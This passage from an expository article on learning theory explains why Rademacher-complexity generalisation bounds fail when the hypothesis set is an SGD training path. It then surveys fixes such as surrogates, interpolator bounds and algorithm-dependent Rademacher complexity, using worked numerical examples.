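# Rademacher complexity when the hypothesis set is the path of a training run

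## How a bound is proved for a fixed set of models

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Many such bounds in statistical learning theory rest on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random noise. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general bounds of this kind and applied them to decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The standard theorem assumes that the set of models is fixed before the data are seen. A neural network's training run instead produces a sequence of models that depends partly on the data. The details of the classical proof show why the theorem does not directly cover such a sequence.

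### Loss, risk and the generalisation gap

A model here is a vector w of real numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. An example z is one item of data, typically an input and its correct output. The loss ℓ(w, z) is a number between 0 and B that measures the error of model w on example z. In classification, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so B = 1.

Examples come independently from a distribution that nobody knows. The expected risk R(w) is the average loss of w over that distribution, and for the same reason nobody can compute it. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the training sample S = (z_1, …, z_n):

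R_S(w) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(w, z_i).

The generalisation gap of w is R(w) − R_S(w).

Training usually means lowering the empirical risk by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the algorithm picks a small random batch of training examples, computes the gradient of the average loss on that batch, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

w_{k+1} = w_k − η · (gradient of the batch loss at w_k),

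where η is the step size. The successive vectors w_0, w_1, w_2 and so on are the iterates.

If a model w is chosen without looking at S, its empirical risk is an average of n independent numbers with mean R(w), so it is probably close to R(w). With B = 1 and 50,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the gap below 0.0055 with probability 95%. This argument fails for a trained model, because training selects w for its low losses on S, and those losses are then no longer a fair sample of how w behaves. The classical solution is to bound the gap simultaneously for every model that training could have selected, so that the bound holds however the selection was made.

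There is a second reason to bound the whole set, even when the final iterate already has a guarantee. Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*, point out that the choice of when to stop training is often arbitrary, and that the usual last-iterate bounds do not hold when the stopping time depends on the data, as it does when someone stops because the training loss has flattened. A bound on all iterates together holds for any stopping rule. They also argue that an optimiser's movement around a local minimum can reflect properties of that minimum that a single end point would not.

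The set over which a bound must hold is the hypothesis set, written W. The quantity to control is its worst-case gap,

G_S(W) = sup_{w ∈ W} [ R(w) − R_S(w) ],

where "sup" means the largest value, or the least upper bound if there is no largest.

### Matching random signs

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, motivate Rademacher complexity with a thought experiment. R(w) cannot be computed, so they split the sample at random into two halves and compare the average loss on each. If ε_i is +1 for examples in the first half and −1 for examples in the second, the difference between the two averages is (2/n) Σ_i ε_i ℓ(w, z_i). If, for a typical random split, W contains a model that makes this difference large, low loss on one half is poor evidence of low loss on the other.

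The definition replaces the equal split by a separate coin toss for each example, and drops the factor 2. The empirical Rademacher complexity of W on the sample S is

Rad_S(W) = E_ε sup_{w ∈ W} (1/n) Σ_i ε_i ℓ(w, z_i),

where E_ε is the average over all sign patterns.

Two models and two examples are enough to compute one by hand. Suppose model a has losses (0, 1) on the two examples and model b has losses (1, 0). There are four equally likely sign patterns:

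| Signs | Signed average, model a | Signed average, model b | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| +, − | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −, + | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| −, − | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The last column averages to 1/4, so Rad_S({a, b}) = 1/4. Any single model, such as a, has complexity 0 because its signed averages cancel. Adding two models with losses (0, 0) and (1, 1) to {a, b} changes the largest values to 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which raises the complexity to 1/2. This is the maximum at any sample size for losses between 0 and 1. For a given sign pattern, the signed average is largest when a model has loss 1 on the plus examples and loss 0 on the minus examples. It then equals the fraction of signs that are plus, which is 1/2 on average. A set reaches the maximum if it contains such a model for every sign pattern.

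### The proof, step by step

The theorem, in the form that Dupuis and colleagues give it, runs as follows. Let the loss lie in [0, B] and let W be a hypothesis set fixed before the sample. Then with probability at least 1 − ζ over the draw of S,

G_S(W) ≤ 2 Rad_S(W) + 3B √( log(1/ζ) / (2n) ),

with natural logarithms here and throughout. The first three steps below bound the average of G_S(W) over samples, and the fourth turns that into a statement about the one sample at hand.

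Introduce first a second sample S′ = (z_1′, …, z_n′), independent of S and from the same distribution. The literature often calls it a ghost sample, since, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, nobody needs to draw it in practice. Its use is to replace the unknown R(w) by an average over finitely many examples: for each w, R(w) is the expectation of R_S′(w). The largest of several expectations is never more than the expectation of the largest, so

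E_S G_S(W) ≤ E_{S,S′} sup_{w ∈ W} (1/n) Σ_i [ ℓ(w, z_i′) − ℓ(w, z_i) ].

Next, pick an index i and exchange z_i with z_i′. All 2n examples are independent and have the same distribution, so the pair of samples is exactly as likely after the exchange as before. Inside the sum, the i-th difference changes sign and the others stay put. **The expectation on the right therefore keeps its value, because W does not depend on the sample and the supremum runs over the same set of models before and after the exchange.**

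The random signs come in at this point. What holds for one exchange holds for any combination of them, so one can multiply the i-th difference by ε_i, for any choice of signs, and leave the expectation as it was. It then also equals its average over random signs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes each sign as a coin flip that decides which member of a pair counts as belonging to S and which to S′. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, which separates the two samples:

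E_S G_S(W) ≤ E sup_{w ∈ W} (1/n) Σ_i ε_i ℓ(w, z_i′) + E sup_{w ∈ W} (1/n) Σ_i (−ε_i) ℓ(w, z_i).

Each term equals the expected value of Rad_S(W), because −ε_i has the same distribution as ε_i and W is the same set in both terms. Hence E_S G_S(W) ≤ 2 E_S Rad_S(W), which is the symmetrisation lemma.

It remains to pass from expectation to high probability. McDiarmid's inequality concerns a function of n independent examples that moves by at most c when one example changes. With probability at least 1 − ζ, such a function exceeds its mean by no more than c √( n log(1/ζ) / 2 ). Apply this to G_S(W) − 2 Rad_S(W). Replacing one example moves the empirical risk of every model by at most B/n, so it moves G_S(W) by at most B/n. It moves Rad_S(W) by at most B/n too, and twice that complexity by at most 2B/n. With c = 3B/n the inequality gives the last term of the theorem, and by symmetrisation the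 mean of the function is at most zero. (This step also needs a fixed W. If a new example brought a new set with it, the change could exceed 3B/n.)

Constants differ slightly between papers. Many papers apply McDiarmid's inequality twice, once to the gap and once to the complexity, and split the failure probability between the two. This replaces the log(1/ζ) above with log(2/ζ), as in Bandeira and colleagues. *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (2023) allows a change of 2B/n per example in each application, so its last term is twice as large. These differences don't affect the rate in n. For B = 1, n = 50,000 and ζ = 0.05, the last term above is 0.016, so the bound's usefulness depends almost entirely on Rad_S(W).

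### Finite sets and covers

For a finite set of N models, Massart's lemma bounds the complexity by

Rad_S(W) ≤ B √( 2 log N / n ).

Let X_w be the signed average of model w. For any t > 0, exp(t E[max_w X_w]) is at most the expected sum of exp(t X_w) over the N models. Each term in the sum has expectation at most exp(t²B²/(2n)), because X_w is a sum of n independent terms of size at most B/n with random signs. Taking logarithms and dividing by t bounds the expected maximum by (log N)/t + tB²/(2n). Setting t = √(2n log N)/B minimizes this bound and gives the lemma.

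For a thousand models fixed in advance, with B = 1 and n = 50,000, the lemma gives √(2 × 6.91 / 50,000) ≈ 0.017. Doubling this and adding the 0.016 from before shows that, with probability 95%, none of the thousand has a gap above 0.05. A million models would raise the complexity term only to 0.024, because the lemma depends on the logarithm of N. The lemma can be quite loose on small cases; for example, it gives 0.83 for the two models and two examples above, where the true value is 0.25.

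Infinite sets need one more idea. Suppose the loss is L-Lipschitz in the weights, meaning that |ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(v, z)| is at most L times the distance between w and v, for every example z. Let N_δ be the covering number of W at radius δ, the fewest balls of radius δ needed to cover W. Then

Rad_S(W) ≤ Lδ + B √( 2 log N_δ / n ).

The proof replaces each model with the centre of a ball of radius δ that contains it. This changes each loss, and therefore each signed average, by at most Lδ. Massart's lemma then bounds the expected maximum of the signed averages over the N_δ centres. We can choose any radius, but a smaller δ reduces the first term of the bound and increases the second.

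For example, let W be all settings of 10 weights between −1 and 1, and measure distance by the largest change in any one weight. For D weights between −b and b, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give the standard estimate that log N_δ is at most D log(2b/δ + 1). With D = 10, b = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is 10 × log 201 ≈ 53. With L = B = 1 and n = 50,000, the covering lemma then gives a bound of 0.01 + 0.046 = 0.056.

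Jiao and colleagues stress that bounds like Massart's lemma and the covering lemma hold for any one sample, with only the signs random. In their own covering proof, the centres may even depend on the sample, as long as they do not depend on the signs. Unlike the symmetrisation lemma, both lemmas therefore stay true for a set of models chosen after seeing S.

### Every setting of a large network's weights

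The set of all possible weight vectors for a neural network contains whatever training produces, but it is far too large to give a useful bound. If the last example had 10 million weights instead of 10, the logarithm of the covering number would be a million times larger, its square root a thousand times larger, and the bound on the complexity about 46, for a loss that cannot exceed 1. A bound above B is vacuous because every model satisfies it anyway. With 50,000 examples and the best choice of radius, this calculation gives a bound on the gap below 1 only for networks with up to about 1,300 weights. The example's L = 1 is also optimistic, since the estimate that Jiao and colleagues use for L grows exponentially with depth for networks with the smooth tanh activation.

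A large number of weights does not by itself rule out a useful bound. For linear models, Bandeira and colleagues show that if the weight vector has length at most b and every input has length at most r, the complexity of the predictions is at most br/√n in any dimension. This leaves open the possibility that the crude cover is the problem, and that a sharper estimate of Rad_S(W) would give a useful bound for the full parameter space.

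For large networks, the bound is too large to be useful. Dupuis and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2017), who found that neural networks can fit random labels. If a network can fit any labelling of the training inputs in a two-class problem, then for every sign pattern some setting of the weights is wrong on exactly the plus examples and right on the rest. Rad_S(W) then reaches its maximum of 1/2, and the theorem bounds the gap by more than 1. Dupuis and colleagues also state a lower bound for fixed sets. The expected largest gap, in absolute value, is at least half the expected Rademacher complexity, minus B/(2√n). With complexity 1/2 and 50,000 examples, that is about 0.25. The set therefore contains models with large gaps, and even a sharper proof could not bring a bound on the expected largest gap below this value.

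Choosing a smaller fixed set may not help. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued that if the set does not depend on the sample S, even the tightest bound over it may be vacuous, even when the set is chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution. The alternative is to leave out the models that training never reaches. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, observe that a learning algorithm visits only a thin part of the parameter space, and that this part depends on S.

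## Why the proof fails for a training path

### Which set to bound

A bound for a training run can cover the final model alone, every iterate, or only the iterates after some step K_1, by which time the training loss has levelled off. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, include all three cases by treating a learning algorithm as a map from a sample and the optimiser's randomness to a set of weight vectors. Their definition also covers continuous-time training, in which a differential equation with random noise replaces the separate steps and the path is a curve.

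Another candidate is the set on which the optimiser settles. With a constant step size, the iterates of SGD usually keep moving around a region of low loss, and the settled set is the part of that region they would keep visiting if training never stopped. A finite run reaches only some of its points. Dupuis and colleagues also mention the set of all minimisers of the empirical risk, which for a large network can include models that training never reaches.

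The training path is the set of all iterates, written W_S because it depends on the sample S. Adding models to a set cannot lower its worst-case gap, so a bound on W_S also covers the late iterates and the final model. W_S also depends on the order of the batches, but we can draw that order before seeing the data, so it does not invalidate the proof. The proof fails because W_S depends on S, and this problem remains even if the set contains only the final model.

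### The step that fails

The proof for a fixed set begins by replacing the unknown risk with the average loss on a second sample S′. This still works for a training path. Once S is known, so is W_S, and S′ is independent of both. Hence

E_S G_S(W_S) ≤ E_{S,S′} sup_{w ∈ W_S} (1/n) Σ_i [ ℓ(w, z_i′) − ℓ(w, z_i) ].

Next the proof exchanges z_i with z_i′. With a fixed set, this only flips the sign of the i-th difference. With a training path, it also replaces z_i with z_i′ in the training data, so the optimiser takes different steps and the supremum runs over a different path. The classical proof requires that flipping the sign leave the distribution of the expression unchanged, but flipping it while keeping the old path changes the distribution. Training has lowered the loss on z_i but not on z_i′, so the i-th difference tends to be positive on the old path and negative after the flip.

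The case n = 1 is enough to see this. Let an example be just a label, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let training on z return the model w that always predicts z. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The model is always right on z and wrong on z′ half of the time, so ℓ(w, z′) − ℓ(w, z) averages 1/2. The average is still 1/2 if we exchange the two labels and retrain, but it is −1/2 if we exchange them in the formula and keep the old model.

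A correct version of the step does exist, but in it the signs also affect the training sample. For a sign pattern ε, let S_ε be the sample that keeps z_i where ε_i = +1 and takes z_i′ where ε_i = −1. The right-hand side of the inequality above then equals

E sup_{w ∈ W_{S_ε}} (1/n) Σ_i ε_i [ ℓ(w, z_i′) − ℓ(w, z_i) ].

Rademacher complexity averages over signs with the set of models fixed. In a training path, the set changes with the signs, so the expression does not split into two copies of Rad_S(W_S). The last step of the classical proof, which applies McDiarmid's inequality, also fails because replacing one example can change the whole path.

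### A model that memorises coin flips

The error is easy to miss because Rad_S(W_S) can still be computed correctly, and Massart's lemma still bounds it. The proof fails only at the step that uses this complexity to bound the generalization gap, and without that step the two may be unrelated.

Suppose the inputs never repeat and every label is an independent fair coin flip. Training stores the labels of the training inputs and predicts 0 for any other input. The resulting model has empirical risk 0. Its expected risk is 1/2, since no model can predict a fair coin flip better than chance, so its generalisation gap is 1/2 on every sample. But the empirical Rademacher complexity of a single model is 0, so with B = 1 and 50,000 examples, the misapplied theorem would put the gap below 0.016 with 95% confidence.

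The proof also fails for a longer path. Misapplied to 1,000 iterates, the theorem bounds the gap by 0.05, as it would for 1,000 models fixed in advance. If the last iterate is the memoriser, the true worst-case gap is at least ten times that, and the bound is wrong on every sample instead of the one in twenty that the theorem allows. Such a path is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues found that neural networks can fit random labels.

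The mistake is to count only 1,000 models, because a set fixed in advance must hold every model that training could have returned. Even with the inputs held fixed, there are 2^50,000 possible labellings, and each gives a different memoriser. Putting 1,000 × 2^50,000 models into Massart's lemma gives 1.18, which is a useless bound on a quantity that cannot exceed 1/2. Almost all of this figure comes from the number of possible paths rather than the 1,000 models on each path.

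### The union of paths over likely samples

With coin-flip labels there is nothing to learn, and no valid bound could be small. On ordinary data, training might return similar models for most samples. One could then try to repair the proof by choosing a collection C of samples with probability at least 1 − ζ and letting H be the union of the paths W_S over all S in C. H depends on the data distribution and the algorithm, but not on the drawn sample, so the classical theorem applies to it. If the drawn sample is in C, its path lies inside H.

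Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured one aspect of how large H has to be. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and compared the weights learned on two independent samples from the same initialisation. The distance between these weights is a lower bound on the diameter of the union. With a batch size of 1, it grew with the number of examples n, as did the distance from the initialisation. Two published bounds that depend on such norms also grew, roughly as n^0.68, while the test error fell as n^−0.43. With batches of 32, the bounds fell, but only as n^−0.23, against n^−0.44 for the test error.

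Better bounds might avoid these norms, so Nagarajan and Kolter asked what the best possible bound of this type could achieve. Let w_S be the final model trained on S, with the optimiser's randomness fixed. Their tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound is the smallest number u for which some collection C, of probability at least 1 − ζ, satisfies

|R(w_S) − R_T(w_S)| ≤ u for all S and T in C.

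Uniform convergence means that empirical and expected risk are close for all models in a set at once. The set here, {w_S : S in C}, contains only final models, and shrinking it further would exclude models that the algorithm returns. A union of whole paths contains this set, so the corresponding number for paths is at least u.

This definition allows the samples S and T to differ, and the argument depends on that. In the simplest example, the inputs are Gaussian vectors, and the learner returns the correct labelling rule except that it gives the wrong label at −x for every training input x. A new input has probability 0 of being one of those points, so the training error, the test error and the gap between them are all 0. But the reflected sample −S, with correct labels, has the same distribution as S, and the returned rule w_S mislabels every point in it.

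Leaving out a fraction ζ of the samples does not help if ζ is below 1/2. The chance that S or −S is missing from C is at most 2ζ, so some sample remains in C together with its reflection, and u = 1. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that the excluded collection must be the same for every model.

Symmetrisation works in both directions, so for a fixed set H the expected largest value of R_S(w) − R(w) is also at most 2 E_S Rad_S(H). In the same example with ζ = 0.05, the reflection −T of a fresh sample T lies in C with probability at least 0.95. When it does, the set contains the model trained on −T, which has zero risk but is wrong on every example in T. Twice the expected complexity is therefore at least 0.95, so on average the classical theorem gives a vacuous or nearly vacuous bound for a learner whose true gap is 0.

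### A linear classifier with its noise reversed

That learner is artificial, but Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the same failure occurs for a linear classifier trained by gradient descent. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal coordinates form the vector 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise vector is about 32.

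Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example to increase y times the classifier's output. This leaves signal weights of 2nu and noise weights equal to the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. An input is classified correctly when y times the output is positive. Its approximate value is easy to work out:

| Input | From the signal | From the input's own noise | Total |
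|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The noise in the other training examples adds a random error with a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D). With D = 1,000n, this is about 1, so the classifier gets about 4 in 100,000 new inputs wrong. But it misclassifies every training example once the noise is reversed. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as likely as the original.

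The rest of the argument adds up the probabilities of four failures. For a random S, the probability is at most ζ that S is outside C, at most ζ that the reversed sample is outside C, at most ζ that w_S has risk above a small number τ, and at most 2ζ/3 that w_S classifies any point of the reversed sample correctly. These probabilities sum to less than 1 when ζ ≤ 1/4, so some S avoids all four. For that S, the risk is at most τ and the empirical risk on the reversed sample is 1. So if D is large enough (of order n log n for fixed ζ and τ), the true gap is at most τ while u is at least 1 − τ, which proves the theorem.

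The theorem shows that a better description of the noise weights cannot make the bound work, because the set already contains only models that the algorithm returns, and C can exclude any sample that leads to a risk above τ. Nagarajan and Kolter also show that a bound with a separate value for each model, such as one based on the length of its weight vector, fails in the same way.

### Two spheres

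For a neural network trained in the usual way, the evidence comes from an experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter. They placed two classes on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Their network had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units, which output max(0, x). They trained it by SGD, with a step size of 0.1 and batches of 64, until it classified 99% of the data by a margin of 10. As the number of examples rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as n^−0.5. They then moved every training point to the other sphere along the same ray and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000 of them. Since both classes are uniform over their spheres, the moved sample has the same distribution as the original, so the argument from the linear case applies here too.

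The effect depends on the set-up. Nagarajan and Kolter report that SGD classifies the moved points perfectly when the outer radius is 2, and that the effect is also weaker when there are too many examples for the size of the network.

Once a ReLU network fits a training point on one sphere, it tends to give the same class to the point on the other sphere that lies on the same ray from the origin. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann, 2021) traces this to the output bias, the constant that the last layer adds. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the predicted class cannot change along a ray, and a small output bias barely alters this.

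Bachmann and colleagues worked this out exactly for infinitely wide networks trained with squared loss, where a closed formula gives the trained model. Let the inner and outer spheres have radii r_1 and r_2. Accuracy on the moved points depends on a quantity that grows with the bias and typically with the number of examples. Accuracy is 0 until this quantity passes r_1/(r_2 − r_1), then equals the share of the training data on the outer sphere until the quantity passes r_2/(r_2 − r_1), and is 1 after that. For radii 1 and 1.11, these thresholds are 9.1 and 10.1. Their approximation for very large samples puts the quantity at (r_1 + r_2)/(r_2 − r_1), or 19.2, which is above both thresholds, so the effect disappears with enough data. For an outer radius of 2, the thresholds fall to 1 and 2, which fits what Nagarajan and Kolter saw. A finite network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units showed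 the same jumps in accuracy when Bachmann and colleagues increased its bias.

They conclude that the failure comes from data whose classes differ only in their distance from the origin, and that it does not carry over directly to other datasets. This seriously weakens the sphere experiment as evidence about ordinary deep learning, but it does not affect the linear theorem. It also does not prove that a uniform bound would be small for a network with a larger bias, because classifying the moved points correctly removes only one way of showing that the bound is large.

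### How far the result reaches

Nagarajan and Kolter prove that uniform bounds are vacuous for particular constructions (the linear classifier, and an infinitely wide network with exponential activations in which only the output layer learns). They also report the sphere experiment. For deep networks in general, they conjecture that SGD finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations specific to the sample. They leave open the possibility that uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. Leroux and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they summarise it as a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning because such sets contain models that memorise noise.

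The proof also fails for a different reason in these examples. Some models do much worse on the sample than on new data. This is harmless in practice, but a two-sided bound has to allow for it, and so does Rademacher complexity. The gap in the other direction can be tiny. In the linear case every model in the trimmed set can have a risk of at most τ, so R(w) − R_S(w), and therefore the worst-case gap G_S, is also at most τ. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their result would not apply to a truly one-sided bound. They add that existing techniques are two-sided, including the standard ways of turning PAC-Bayesian bounds, which concern randomised models, into bounds for a single network.

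Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, extended the failure to one-sided bounds under the stronger requirement that the set work for a whole class of distributions, for example one for every direction of the signal. Such a set has to include models trained for other directions, and these can have high risk on the distribution at hand. The requirement seems reasonable for a bound that someone wants to use, since in practice nobody knows the true direction beforehand, but it rules out a set tailored to one known distribution.

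Glasgow and colleagues also proved that learning can succeed where these bounds fail. Their result concerns the margin, which is the smallest value of y times the output over the training sample, for weights of a given length. In a linear problem and a two-layer network problem, every model close to the largest possible margin has almost no test error when the signal is strong enough. When the signal is too weak for uniform convergence, a model with half the largest margin may not generalise at all. Classical margin bounds change smoothly with the margin, so they cannot capture such an abrupt change in generalisation.

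### Bounding a surrogate instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep uniform convergence but apply it to a different model. Let w be the trained model and Q a surrogate, a model or a random mixture of models that behaves similarly but depends less on the sample. Then

E[R(w) − R_S(w)] = E[R(w) − R(Q)] + E[R(Q) − R_S(Q)] + E[R_S(Q) − R_S(w)].

This holds for any Q, as long as the three terms are finite. Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term, the surrogate's gap. The other two measure how much the replacement changes the risk and the empirical risk.

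The first example from Negrea and colleagues is close to the reflected Gaussian sample. Inputs are strings of 2d bits, and the learner is wrong only on strings that are exact opposites of training inputs. A two-sided bound over everything it can return is almost 1. Negrea and colleagues build the surrogate by replacing the first k bits of each training input with random bits and averaging the learner over the replacements. The surrogate errs on the opposite of a training input only when all k random bits match the original ones, so the error on the opposite sample drops from 1 to about 2^−k. With strings of 100 bits and 50,000 examples, replacing 30 bits gives a bound of about 0.0007 on the learner's expected gap.

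The second illustration is linear regression with more features than examples, where the trained model is the shortest weight vector that fits the noisy training labels exactly. Its empirical risk is 0 and its expected risk is at least the noise variance σ², so its gap cannot vanish. Negrea and colleagues prove that uniform convergence also fails here. Their surrogate is the shortest weight vector that fits the labels without noise. Under conditions on the input covariance that Bartlett and colleagues introduced in 2019, the surrogate's gap vanishes uniformly and the trained model's expected risk tends to σ², the best possible value. (In an earlier version, Negrea and colleagues claimed this under slightly weaker conditions, but they withdrew that claim after Alexander Tsigler found an error.) The third term of the decomposition tends to σ², so it accounts for the entire limiting gap. Negrea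 and colleagues acknowledge that uniform convergence explains only part of the result.

It is hard to find a surrogate for a real network. If the boundaries are simple apart from tiny fluctuations, as conjectured, the simple part could serve as the surrogate. Bachmann and colleagues tried this on the spheres by splitting the infinitely wide network's prediction into components and keeping only the most important one. That component classified the training and test data perfectly but still failed on the moved points when the sample was small.

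### Keeping only models that fit the sample

Another response lets the set depend on the sample in a limited way, by including only models with zero training error. This excludes the models that make the two-sided bound useless, because they have high loss on the sample. The restriction has long been standard for data without noise. Zhou and colleagues proposed it for noisy regression in 2020, and Koehler, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) that it works for linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

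Let w* be the true weight vector and let V be the average squared length of an input. For any b at least as large as the length of w*, they show that with high probability every w of length at most b that fits the sample exactly satisfies

R(w) ≤ (1 + γ) b² V / n,

where γ tends to 0 as n grows. When the input variance is spread over enough directions, the shortest such w has length of about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/V). Substituting this for b gives a risk of about (σ + ‖w*‖√(V/n))², which tends to σ² when ‖w*‖√(V/n) tends to 0. The leading constant matters here: an extra factor of 2 would leave a limit of 2σ², and the bound would no longer show that the model is as good as possible.

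Koehler and colleagues also explain why this does not conflict with Bartlett and Long (2020), who showed that no tight bound on the excess risk can depend only on the learned model and the sample size. That result applies to bounds that do not use the training error, whereas the argument here relies mostly on knowing that the training error is zero.

Koehler and colleagues' theorem applies to predictors that fit the sample exactly. The early iterates of a training path do not fit it, and with noisy gradients the later ones may fit it only approximately. The theorem therefore covers at most the end of a path, and only for linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

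## Exchanging examples with a second sample

For a training path, symmetrisation led to the expression

E sup_{w ∈ W_{S_ε}} (1/n) Σ_i ε_i [ ℓ(w, z_i′) − ℓ(w, z_i) ],

in which the signs also choose the mixed sample S_ε, and with it the set of models. Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity*, get past this point by enlarging the set until it no longer depends on the signs.

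### One set for every sign pattern

Choosing one example from each pair (z_i, z_i′) in two samples of n examples gives 2^n mixed samples. Let Ŵ be the set of all models produced by training on each mixed sample. Ŵ has at most 2^n members if the algorithm returns one model, and is the union of 2^n paths if it returns a path. The algorithm-dependent Rademacher complexity is Rad_S(Ŵ).

The path W_{S_ε} lies inside Ŵ for every ε, so taking the supremum over Ŵ can only raise the expression above. Ŵ depends on the 2n examples but not on the signs, so the last step of the classical proof works again:

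E_S G_S(W_S) ≤ E sup_{w ∈ Ŵ} (1/n) Σ_i ε_i ℓ(w, z_i′) + E sup_{w ∈ Ŵ} (1/n) Σ_i (−ε_i) ℓ(w, z_i).

With the examples held fixed, averaging over signs turns the two terms into Rad_S′(Ŵ) and Rad_S(Ŵ). Exchanging all of S with all of S′ leaves Ŵ as it was, so both have the same expectation, and

E_S G_S(W_S) ≤ 2 E_{S,S′} Rad_S(Ŵ).

Sachs and colleagues state this for an algorithm with a single output, but the proof is the same for a path. If the algorithm is random, we first fix its starting weights and batch order, and the bound holds for each choice.

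The model that memorises coin flips is a good check on the bound. Its own Rademacher complexity was 0, although its gap is 1/2. A model in Ŵ is right on z_i if its mixture contained z_i, and otherwise it predicts 0, which is wrong when the label is 1. For any sign pattern, some mixture leaves out exactly the examples in S with a plus sign. The signed average loss of the model trained on that mixture is the fraction of examples in S that have both a plus sign and the label 1. That fraction averages 1/4, and the bound is twice this, or 1/2, which equals the true gap.

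The learner that errs only at reflections of its training inputs posed the opposite problem, because its gap is 0 but a bound over a fixed set was nearly vacuous. Models in Ŵ err only at reflections of points in the two samples, and with probability 1 no such reflection is in S. Every model in Ŵ then has zero loss on S, so the complexity is also 0. Ŵ excludes models trained on unrelated samples such as −S, which the fixed set included.

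### A version that holds with high probability

For a single output ŵ and losses in [0, B], Sachs and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − ζ,

R(ŵ) − R_S(ŵ) ≤ 4 ess sup Rad_S(Ŵ) + B √( 8 log(2/ζ) / n ).

The essential supremum, "ess sup", is the smallest number that Rad_S(Ŵ) exceeds with probability 0 over the draw of both samples. It is the worst case over samples, apart from events of probability 0.

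Replacing one example can change the trained model completely, so McDiarmid's inequality does not apply to the gap as a function of the sample. Sachs and colleagues apply the inequality to the signs instead.

Suppose the trained model has a gap of at least t, where t ≥ B√(2 log 2/n). Then, with probability at least 1/2, its average losses on a second sample S′ and on S differ by at least t/2. The probability of such a gap is therefore at most twice the probability of such a difference. The proof then fixes all 2n examples and randomises only the signs. Ŵ does not change, and flipping one sign changes the largest signed difference by at most 2B/n, so McDiarmid's inequality applies. It gives a threshold for each pair of samples, but t must be a single number chosen in advance, so it must be large enough for the worst pair.

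Taking the worst case over samples can make the bound much looser. For the memoriser, the complexity averages 1/4 but rises to 1/2 when every label in S is 1, which happens with probability 2^−n. With n = 50,000 such a sample will never occur in practice, yet allowing for it doubles the complexity term. An older paper, Herbrich and Williamson's *Algorithmic Luckiness*, avoids the worst case. It also covers only what the algorithm could learn from rearrangements of a double sample, but it lets the bound depend on a score of the actual training sample. The score has to predict, with high probability, how large a cover the double sample needs.

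### Updates that shrink distances

This argument is useful only if we can bound Rad_S(Ŵ). Counting the models does not give a useful bound, since 2^n models can match any pattern of signs. For SGD on a well-behaved loss, however, most of the 2^n final models lie very close together.

Suppose that each example's loss, as a function of the weights, is α-strongly convex and β-smooth, which roughly means that its curvature lies between α and β in every direction. (For a linear model, the squared loss on one example is flat in all directions but one, so in practice the strong convexity comes from a penalty on large weights.) Take two weight vectors that differ by Δ, and let g be the difference between their gradients on the same example. Strong convexity gives g·Δ ≥ α‖Δ‖², and smoothness gives g·Δ ≥ ‖g‖²/β. After one step on that example, the squared distance is

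‖Δ − ηg‖² = ‖Δ‖² − 2η g·Δ + η²‖g‖².

Apply the smoothness inequality to a fraction βη/2 of the middle term and the strong convexity inequality to the rest. The terms in ‖g‖² cancel, which leaves

‖Δ − ηg‖² ≤ γ²‖Δ‖², with γ² = 1 − 2αη + αβη².

For any step size between 0 and 2/β, γ is below 1, so each step shrinks the distance between the two vectors by a fixed factor. Projecting the weights back onto a convex set after each step does not increase this distance. *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers* (Park, Şimşekli and Erdogdu, 2022) introduced this contraction argument for covering the models that SGD can reach.

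Sachs and colleagues use it with fixed starting weights and a fixed order in which SGD visits the indices, one example per step. Before the last m steps, the runs on any two mixed samples are at most R apart, where R is the diameter of the allowed set of weights. If the samples agree on every example used in those steps, both runs apply the same m updates and finish at most γ^m R apart. The last m steps draw on at most m pairs of examples, so there are at most 2^m ways to choose one example from each pair, and one final model for each choice can serve as the centre of a ball. So 2^m balls of radius γ^m R cover Ŵ, however many weights the model has and however long it trained.

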